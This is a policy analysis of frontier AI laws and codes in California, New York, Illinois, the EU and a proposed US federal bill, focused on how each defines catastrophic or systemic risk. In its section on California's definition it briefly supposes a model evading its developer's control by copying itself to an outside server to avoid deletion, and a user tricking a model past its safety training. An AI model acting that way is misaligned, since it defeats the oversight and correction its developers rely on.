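# Catastrophic Harm in AI Regulation and the Question of a Common Core of Requirements

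## The laws, codes and commitments at issue

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules that governments apply to companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of it is recent. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. In July 2026, six members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would apply nationwide. Legislators wrote much of this law to address catastrophic harm, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack with no human in charge.

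The texts look alike, and in places even their wording matches. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine of them up to June 2026 and finds signs of an emerging but imperfect consensus. If the consensus is real, governments might be able to settle on one common set of requirements, but they would still have a good deal to negotiate if the texts mostly share only vocabulary. Whether the consensus is real depends partly on what kind of texts these are and partly on how strictly one defines "agreement".

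### Models, compute and developers

The US laws start from the foundation model, which is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a threshold. New York's law and the federal bill both set that threshold at 10^26 operations. The abbreviation FLOP, for floating-point operation, is easily confused with FLOPS, which usually means operations per second. Compute serves as a proxy for what a model can do, and people dispute how good a proxy it is.

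Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. Because of this risk of theft, New York, Illinois and the federal bill all require a large developer to explain how it secures its unreleased weights.

A developer trains a model, and a deployer puts one to use, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with a system it bought. EU law calls the developer a "provider". The American frontier laws place most of their duties on developers and few on deployers. A National Law Review summary of the Illinois law makes this explicit, and the federal bill would leave regulating deployers and users to the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a company counts as a frontier developer once it begins a sufficiently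 large training run, so it need not have released anything.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which is something developers do. OpenAI deploys a model when it releases one, but that does not make it a deployer in the sense that the bank is.

### Who writes the rules, and what a breach costs

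A company that breaks a statute can face a penalty. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq. The Illinois figures are the same. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so a person injured by a model cannot sue under it. New York's statute also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services issue regulations, including further reporting requirements.

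A code of practice falls between a law and a voluntary commitment. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure, but it states these four duties too broadly for a compliance officer to work out what to do. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, of July 2025, supplies the detail. Outside experts led the drafting in working groups, with companies and civil society groups taking part. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Each company can choose whether to sign, but one that doesn't must show in some other way that it meets the four duties.

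Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose committees draw many of their experts from the industries concerned. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes guidance that serves a similar purpose. Companies are not fined merely for ignoring a standard, but statutes can include standards in the duties they impose. New York requires large developers to describe how their safety frameworks (written accounts of how they identify and reduce severe risks) incorporate national standards. Illinois requires the frameworks to address international and industry standards as well.

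The last kind is the voluntary commitment, which companies write themselves or negotiate with governments. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, signed by 20 leading AI companies. Their short name comes from the summit in Seoul. CSIS attributed their light-touch approach to negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. A company that breaks such a commitment risks little beyond its reputation. In June 2026, the White House also set up a voluntary framework, under which companies may give the federal government access to models before release.

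In practice these kinds overlap. Illinois will be able to penalize a large developer for not following the framework it has published. A company might take a practice from a voluntary standard, put it in the framework that the statute requires, and then be legally bound to follow it. Because the company chose the practice that the law makes binding, it is easy to overestimate how much two laws have in common.

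Of the nine texts in the CSIS comparison, three are now statutes, in California, New York and Illinois. Another is a bill that a governor vetoed, and two are bills at earlier stages in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that the AI company Anthropic addressed to legislators. Agreement among these texts is therefore stronger evidence of what people working on AI policy think sensible than of what governments are willing to enforce.

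### The veto of SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The later American laws look as they do because of a vetoed California bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have had to be able to switch off models under their control. The bill also covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power, and it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

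Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering how sensitive the setting was, and he wanted a law based on more empirical analysis. But he did not reject the bill's aim. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

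Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put its recommendations into law. California State Assembly staff called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". It dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing providers, leaving mostly disclosure requirements. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a guide to the act by the law firm Goodwin, developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

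The working group answered the governor's complaint about evidence. But SB 53 still selects models by training compute and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, so his complaint about small but dangerous models applies to it at least as well as to SB 1047. The large change was that SB 53 requires much less of developers. This suggests, though the veto message does not settle it, that the weight of the duties contributed more to the veto of SB 1047 than the choice of models did.

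New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment containing them. The amendment brought the act closer to California's, with the same thresholds and, according to Mondaq, the same language for the safety framework. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which added a mandatory annual audit by an outside body.

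| Instrument | Main dates | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary commitment | 20 signatory companies |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | None | Dead |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Enacted June 2024; duties apply from August 2025 | Statute | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the AI Act | In use |
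| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | Statute | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | Statute | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Statute | Takes effect January 1, 2027; main duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | None; a bill | In committee, under revision |

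As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in operation. In Illinois, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state from January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor are still a year away. The only American evidence of how these laws work in practice therefore comes from less than twelve months under California's law.

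The federal bill is even further from taking effect. Its lead sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the House sent it to two committees on the day they introduced it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. She published a summary of the new version on November 19. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and one of the main changes concerns how far federal law should displace state law. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER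 Act is therefore still a proposal, and details of it in this report come from the July text unless otherwise stated.

### Three tests of agreement

The common core of a group of rules is the set of duties that all of them impose in substance, even under different names. What New York calls a "frontier AI framework", for example, other texts call a "safety and security protocol", and that difference alone does not exclude it from the core.

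The size of the common core depends on which texts are compared. CSIS found security measures, such as protection of the model weights, in eight of its nine texts. The exception was Anthropic's proposal, which is not binding. Security therefore counts as part of the core only if the proposal is excluded. Neither including nor excluding it is wrong, but a claim about the common core means little unless readers know which texts it covers.

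The other source of confusion is what makes two rules the same. Suppose that two countries each have a law about car brakes. One requires the manufacturer to fit brakes to all four wheels, and the other requires the dealer to tell the buyer when a mechanic last checked them. The laws address the same subject, which is the weakest test of agreement, but they have no duty in common.

Now suppose that both countries require the manufacturer to measure each car's stopping distance and publish the result. The two laws impose the same duty, but they do not make the cars equally safe. A car that takes 40 metres to stop from a given speed complies, and so does one that takes 90, as long as the manufacturer publishes the correct figure. The strictest test is whether both laws require the same level of safety, which they do only if they set the same maximum stopping distance.

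AI laws often address the same subject but impose different duties. Illinois will require an independent audit every year, while California only requires a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators, so a company could comply with California's law without any outside evaluation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) draws a parallel between the EU's AI Act and an earlier draft of the federal bill because both require a system to be checked before it reaches the market. But it acknowledges that the American draft called for an independent assessor, while the European manufacturer may declare its own product compliant. The parallel also relies on the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which are separate from its rules for general-purpose models.

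The duty test is harder, but some of the rules pass it. The strongest example is the duty to publish a safety framework, because New York adopted California's wording for it. CSIS counts four such measures across all the texts it reviews: having a framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. These measures require having a process and telling people about it, much as a rule might require a carmaker to measure a car's stopping distance and publish it.

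There is much less to compare on the level of safety required. Staff of the California State Assembly, analysing an earlier draft of SB 53, wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. In the car example, each manufacturer would choose its own stopping distance and have to disclose it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act goes further for the very largest developers. A federally licensed outside body would judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. This is a required level of safety of a sort, but not a numerical one. It resembles a law requiring a car to stop within a distance that is acceptable given how useful the car is. Two competent inspectors could apply that law to the same car and disagree.

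## What the laws count as a catastrophic harm

The heavier duties in the three state laws mostly depend on the term "catastrophic risk". California's SB 53, for example, defines a safety framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer can leave any other danger out of its framework without breaking the law. The EU's term, "systemic risk", works similarly in the AI Act, but its definition is much broader and contains no numbers.

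### California's definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, has the definition near the start. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material". The risk is that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to a sufficiently large harm. That means more than 50 people dying or suffering serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

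- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

So a harm has to be large and also has to happen in one of the listed ways. Summaries of the law tend to be imprecise about this. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the harm and the three kinds of conduct in a single list, which wrongly suggests that helping someone build a weapon is enough on its own. It also gives the threshold as "50 or more" people, although the law requires more than 50. The synopsis of *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, refers to "more than 50 deaths",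 which leaves out the injured.

A catastrophic risk can exist before anyone is hurt, but SB 53 does not state how probable the harm has to be, and it defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". Suppose a developer believes that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to kill 1,000 people in one incident, and a 90% chance of helping to kill 40 people in another. The expected toll is 1 death for the first incident and 36 for the second. Yet only the first can be a catastrophic risk, and only if a 1 in 1,000 chance is material. In practice the developer is the first to decide whether it is, because its framework has to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

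The model does not have to be the main cause of the harm. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's help and releases it, the terrorist is responsible for the deaths, but the model may still have contributed materially. The model also does not have to be on the market, since the definition covers development, storage and internal use. If a developer stores a model's weights carelessly, the risk that a thief will copy them and use the model to make a nerve agent could be a catastrophic risk.

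Deaths and serious injuries count together, so one death and 50 serious injuries are enough. SB 53 does not define a serious injury. It defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which presumably includes things like trade secrets. But a separate section excludes losses in the value of equity, so if news of a cyberattack cuts a company's market value by $5 billion, none of that loss counts toward the $1 billion threshold.

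No comma separates "arising from a single incident" from the preceding words about property, so a lawyer could argue that the phrase limits only property damage. But the list of conduct is attached to the same phrase. On that reading, the list would also limit only property damage, and a foreseeable and material risk of 51 deaths would count however the model contributed to them. The legislature probably didn't mean that, because the first item on the list is about weapons whose main danger is to people.

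### What falls outside the list

The list leaves out some very large harms. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to attack a hospital network, directing it at each step, and 60 patients die. The risk of this outcome is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even though the deaths exceed the threshold, because the gang supervised the cyberattack, the weapon was not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and the model followed its user's instructions. The answer is less clear if the gang only chose the target and left the model to work alone for a week, because the statute does not define "meaningful" supervision.

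Another gap is that ordinary malfunctions are hard to fit into the list, even though SB 53's opening findings mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". If a model gives hospitals the wrong dose for a common drug and 60 people die, the error is not a cyberattack, and murder normally requires a state of mind that is hard to attribute to a mistaken model. The error would count only if it also involved the model evading someone's control.

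That last item does not require a crime or a weapon, so it is potentially the broadest of the three. The statute does not define evasion. A model copying itself to an outside server to avoid deletion seems to be a clear case. It is harder to say whether a user tricking a model into ignoring its safety training counts, because the user has got around the developer's control but the model itself arguably has not.

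SB 53 also has three express exclusions. The most important covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. If a model repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, the developer does not have to treat the resulting risk as catastrophic. The exclusion probably doesn't apply if the model combines public facts from 40 papers into a working procedure that nobody had written down, because the procedure itself was not public. The statute gives no test for how similar the form has to be.

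The words "other than a foundation model" in SB 53 prevent the output of any foundation model, large or small, from counting as a public source. Without them, once one company's chatbot gave out a dangerous recipe, every other company could call the recipe public. The vetoed SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could get from sources other than a model covered by the bill. *my takes on sb 1047*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes the point that smaller models outside the bill would therefore have counted as public sources. Since those models already made a great deal of information accessible to ordinary people, the exclusion could have become very large.

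Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a military operation that lawfully uses a frontier model is outside the definition no matter how many people it kills. The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

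Several of these limits were added late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exclusions for public information, equity losses and lawful federal activity among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. An earlier draft also defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but the sponsors merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk.

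SB 53 defines catastrophic risk a second time in its chapter protecting whistleblowers. This definition is nearly the same as the first but refers to foundation models instead of frontier models, so it has no compute threshold. The law can therefore protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's safety framework need not cover that model.

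### What New York and Illinois copied

New York copied the main California definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) has the same thresholds, kinds of conduct and three exclusions. A law firm summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, reaches the same conclusion. SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also repeats the definition and, like California's law, excludes equity losses. Another law firm summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. Illinois does not have California's second definition for whistleblowers, so it protects whistleblowers who report a dangerous model only if the model is a frontier model or the developer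 has also broken the act.

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, shared by three states, are the closest agreement anywhere in frontier AI law. But two of the legislatures copied the third, so the agreement is weaker evidence of a common core than if all three had chosen these numbers separately. When legislators in the two largest of these states wrote their own definitions, they came up with different ones.

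| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act, early 2025 text | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage, except for weapons | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
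| Human role in a model's crime | Limited oversight | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight |
| Crimes covered | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion, theft; cyberattacks separately |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
| Clause for other grave harms | Yes | No | No |

The vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was broader in most respects. It covered a model that gave a person "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, so the attack on the hospital network could have counted. It also covered a "series of cyberattacks", and its last clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity. It adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, whereas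 SB 53's $1 billion threshold will slowly fall in real terms.

SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 on one point, the harm caused by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 1047's clause on these weapons covered only mass casualties, while SB 53 also covers $1 billion in property damage. If a radiological device contaminated a port but killed nobody, the harm could have qualified under SB 1047 only through the clause for other grave harms.

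The early text from the New York State Senate required a combined total of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows that this threshold was still in the bill when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The 2026 amendment widened the definition by cutting the required number of victims roughly in half, but also narrowed it by adding the single-incident requirement and the short list of crimes.

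The amendment also changed how closely a developer's work must be connected to harm caused by another person. The early text required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". According to the New York State Senate's text, the version that passed was stricter, requiring that the developer's activities be a "substantial factor" in the harm and that the other person's conduct be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. Few developers could foresee a terrorist attack as a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. The amendment adopted California's "materially contribute" wording and dropped the foreseeability requirement, so the definition now covers more cases of misuse, even though people often describe the amendment as a retreat.

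### Systemic risk in the European Union

Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain of companies and products that build on a model.

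This definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of monetary damage, and it doesn't list what the model must do. It also covers harms that the American definition leaves out. A risk to fundamental rights, such as discrimination on a very large scale, could qualify even if no one is injured or loses property. But a danger that older and weaker models pose just as much may not be systemic, because it isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities.

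Appendix 1 of the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security is more specific. It names four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, including the risk that a model makes such attacks much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out.
- **Loss of control**, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
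- **Cyber offence**, meaning that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**, in which a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion or deception.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks in five broad classes, which the appendix takes from the AI Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix's examples range from major accidents to threats to privacy and democratic processes. Signatories must then consider whether each risk has the characteristics of a systemic one. Under the appendix, this is more likely if, for example, the harm develops very fast, sets off further harm or is hard to reverse.

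The two parts of the appendix differ in how much discretion they give the company. A signatory cannot skip cyber offence as irrelevant, but it can consider its model's effect on public mental health and conclude that the risk is not systemic. Another signatory with a similar model might conclude the opposite. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, can challenge such conclusions.

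Both the EU and American lists include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only the EU's includes manipulation. The limits of the shared subjects also differ. The Code's cyber risk includes help to human hackers, while the state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful supervision or evades someone's control. The Code requires signatories to assess loss of control as a risk in its own right, while the American definition counts a model's escape only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that assessed only what California requires would therefore leave gaps in the EU assessment even on these three subjects.

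### Six hard cases

For each of six outcomes, the table shows whether a foreseeable and material risk of that outcome, and nothing worse, would count under each definition. Every case except the election one involves a model that acts in one of the ways on the American list.

| Outcome | Catastrophic risk (three US states) | Systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths, no other harm | No | Possibly; no minimum number of victims |
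| 60 serious injuries, no deaths | Yes, but the meaning of "serious" is open | Possibly; no minimum number of victims |
| $1.2 billion in lost business, no property damage | Open, probably not | Probably, if the effects spread widely |
| 60 serious injuries spread over 30 incidents | No, unless the 30 are really one | Possibly; no single-incident rule |
| Mass manipulation before an election | No | Yes; the Code names this risk |
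| A break-in that injures no one and damages little | No | Not by itself |

The laws define a catastrophic risk rather than a catastrophic event, so a developer can face such a risk even when the actual harm falls below the threshold. If a model acting alone sabotages a town's water supply and kills 40 people, the toll is below the threshold, but the same attack in a larger city might have killed 400. A developer that could have foreseen the larger attack faced a catastrophic risk all along, and it cannot use the lower toll as proof that it didn't.

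Suppose a model acting alone shuts down a card-payment network for two days. Shops lose $1.2 billion in sales, but the attack destroys no equipment or data and steals no money. Expected sales are not property in the ordinary sense, though a shop's lawyer might argue that the definition includes intangible property and that the attack interfered with the shop's contracts. California and Illinois explicitly exclude lost equity value. Perhaps the legislators thought other financial losses would count unless excluded, or perhaps they only wanted to remove a doubt about shares. The shops would have had a better argument under New York's early phrase, "rights in money or property", and a better one still under SB 1047's unqualified "damage", provided the payment network was critical infrastructure.

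The result for the 30 incidents depends on whether they count as one. Suppose a model injures two people at each of 30 factories. If it attacked all the factories in one night as a single planned operation, a prosecutor could reasonably call that one incident with 60 victims. If 30 unconnected users each lost control of their own copy over a year, the incidents look separate, even if the same flaw in the model explains all of them. The statutes have no rule for cases in between, such as one gang's campaign over several months. How incidents are counted matters because a widely used model is likely to repeat a mistake many times. The EU definition, by contrast, treats the ability to spread at scale as part of what makes a risk systemic.

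The two definitions differ most clearly in the election case. A model that persuades two million people to stay at home on polling day by sending each a different lie injures nobody and damages no property, and persuasion is not on the American list. Even if the campaign led to a riot with 60 serious injuries, the state laws would be hard to apply unless the model had also evaded someone's control. Signatories of the Code must assess this kind of manipulation as one of the four risks, though the Code sets no number of voters at which influence becomes systemic.

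The break-in is the hardest case to classify. Suppose that a model enters a company's network with no human supervising it, looks around and leaves. The outcome is far too small to be catastrophic, and one small intrusion does not have a significant impact on the EU market. But the intrusion is evidence of what the model can do, and the model might also be able to break into a hospital's network. Neither the state laws nor the Code specifies how much evidence of this kind makes a disaster foreseeable rather than merely possible. Separate definitions determine whether the company must report the break-in to a regulator.

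## How much of AI regulation is about catastrophic harm

American laws on frontier models concentrate on catastrophic harm, and the European rules for these models partly do. But only a small part of AI regulation as a whole is about catastrophic harm.

Most state AI bills of 2025 dealt with one or two discrete harms. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note in *The new frontier* that California and New York chose the most catastrophic harms for their frontier laws.

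The EU's rules for general-purpose models are more mixed. Providers must document how their models work, with some exceptions for open-source models, and all providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) goes through the Code of Practice measure by measure. The Code's first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover matters such as whether a company's web crawler obeys a site's instructions to stay out. Only the third chapter, on safety and security, concerns systemic risk, and it applies only to providers of the most powerful models.

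### Counting state laws

The US states are the best place to test the broader claim, because they have passed many separate AI laws and several organisations count them. Their totals for 2025 differ somewhat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives over 1,200 bills introduced and almost 150 enacted. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislation tracker MultiState, gives 1,208 and 144. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counts 159 laws.

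The counts differ partly because CCIA published its count in November, before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and partly because the sources define an AI law differently. For example, MultiState includes a Connecticut law on testing autonomous vehicles, while *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) leaves such vehicles out.

States enacted two frontier laws in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They make up 1.4% of the total if it is 144 and 1.3% if it is 159, so the disagreement hardly matters here.

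Most of the other laws had nothing to do with large-scale danger. By MultiState's count, 67 of the 144 addressed deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Another 27 imposed no duties on anyone, and 22 applied only to governments' own use of AI. The remaining 28, including the two frontier laws, imposed duties on private developers or deployers. Hayden found a similar pattern over a longer period. Of 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, only 33 specifically regulated developers or deployers.

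It is arguably fairer to compare frontier laws only with other rules for companies. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, tracked 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies, and left out bills that mention AI only in passing or update criminal law. Frontier and foundation models made up 2.9% of their classification. Government use had 14.6%, automated decisions in high-risk settings 11.7%, generative AI 10.9%, employment 9.6% and health 8.8%. A separate "AI safety" category, with 5.4%, covers things like safety testing and whistleblower protection. Some of those bills may be about catastrophic harm too, but even if all of them were, the total would be only 8.3%. (The percentages seem to count category labels rather than bills, because the smallest category has 0.4%, and 0.4% of 210 is less than one bill.)

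Gluck and colleagues also list 20 laws from 2025 that impose direct duties on industry, two of which cover frontier models. Nine of the 20 still needed a governor's signature when the list was made, and California's governor later vetoed at least one, so the actual share covering frontier models is slightly above the 10% in the table.

| US state AI laws | Total | On frontier models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
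| All laws of 2025, from MultiState | 144 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Laws of 2025 with duties for private developers or deployers, from MultiState | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| Laws of 2025 with direct duties for industry, from Gluck and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Laws of 2026 up to July 1, from Brennen, plus Illinois SB 315 | 110 | 1 | 0.9% |

The last row draws on *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), which counted 109 AI laws by July 1. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 five days later. Fourteen of the 109 laws regulated companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. The share of frontier laws would still be under 3% if it also included New York's March amendment and Connecticut's SB 5. Including SB 5 is debatable because *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (Engine, 2026), from an advocacy group for startups, describes it as regulating frontier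 developers, while Brennen reports that the only frontier provision to survive was whistleblower protection.

Other ways of sorting the bills lead to the same conclusion. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that more than half of the 2025 bills fell into five subjects: governments' own use of AI, consumer protection, transparency and labelling, child safety, and biometrics including deepfakes. The National Conference of State Legislatures sorted 1,033 bills from that year without a category for frontier models.

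Counting laws gives each one equal weight, though they differ in how many people they affect and how much they require. A deepfake law may add a single offence to a criminal code, while SB 53 applies to the makers of products like ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users according to a report that Hayden cites. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure from a few large companies, whereas a law on automated hiring could require thousands of employers to change how they work. The counts are better evidence of what legislators spend their time on than of how heavily they regulate each subject.

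According to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026), the only major federal law squarely about AI is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists frontier safety as only one item on the next Congress's agenda, alongside data centres, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security.

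### The EU, China and South Korea

The EU put most of its AI rules into one statute, the AI Act, so counting laws would be pointless there, but the act's structure is informative. The act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, grade exams, or serve as safety components in power grids or medical devices. It requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. It also sets rules for general-purpose models.

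As enacted in 2024, the act had 113 articles. The chapter on high-risk systems took up 44 of them and the chapter on general-purpose models six, only some of which concern systemic risk. The high-risk rules also cover some large harms. For example, an AI system that controls a city's water supply could kill many people if it failed. But the act attributes that danger to the system's use, and the system could be far too small to count as a frontier model.

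China has mostly regulated one kind of service at a time. Its rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, and rules for services that imitate human personality and companionship followed in July 2026. These rules are mainly about what a service shows people, whether they know a machine made it, and how it affects them.

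South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, is closer to the European model. Its main category is "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. A separate provision covers models trained with very large amounts of compute.

Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote their overview of more than 40 documents for companies that need to know which rules apply to them. It lists nine American state measures but omits SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though governors had signed both by then. They chose the documents themselves, so the omission is weak evidence about regulation in general. Still, a typical company that uses AI has much more reason to worry about a hiring law than about SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

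### Technical standards

The main technical standards are general as well. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to adopt AI policies, assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, and keep improving how it manages AI. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets these requirements. The standard is as suitable for a bank with a credit-scoring system as for a frontier developer, and it contains no threshold for catastrophic harm.

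The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and similarly broad. It organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. In 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI that lists 12 risks. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another, information security, includes cyberattacks. Most of the rest are ordinary problems such as false statements, bias, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property.

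A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, regulators will presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers. The committee works mainly on topics such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy in these systems. The act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard exists.

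In January 2025 NIST also published a second draft of guidance on managing the risk that people misuse frontier models, with a focus on weapons and cyberattacks. This is much closer to the subject of the frontier laws than NIST's general framework is, but draft voluntary guidance is a weak basis for a legal duty. New York's requirement that developers explain how they incorporate national standards therefore achieves less than it seems to. The general framework can help a developer organise its risk management, but it doesn't specify how much help with a pathogen is too much.

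### Broad laws retreat, narrow laws advance

The counts describe current regulation, but the focus might still be shifting toward catastrophic harm. Over the past two years, the broadest AI laws have suffered setbacks, while the number of frontier laws has risen from zero to three.

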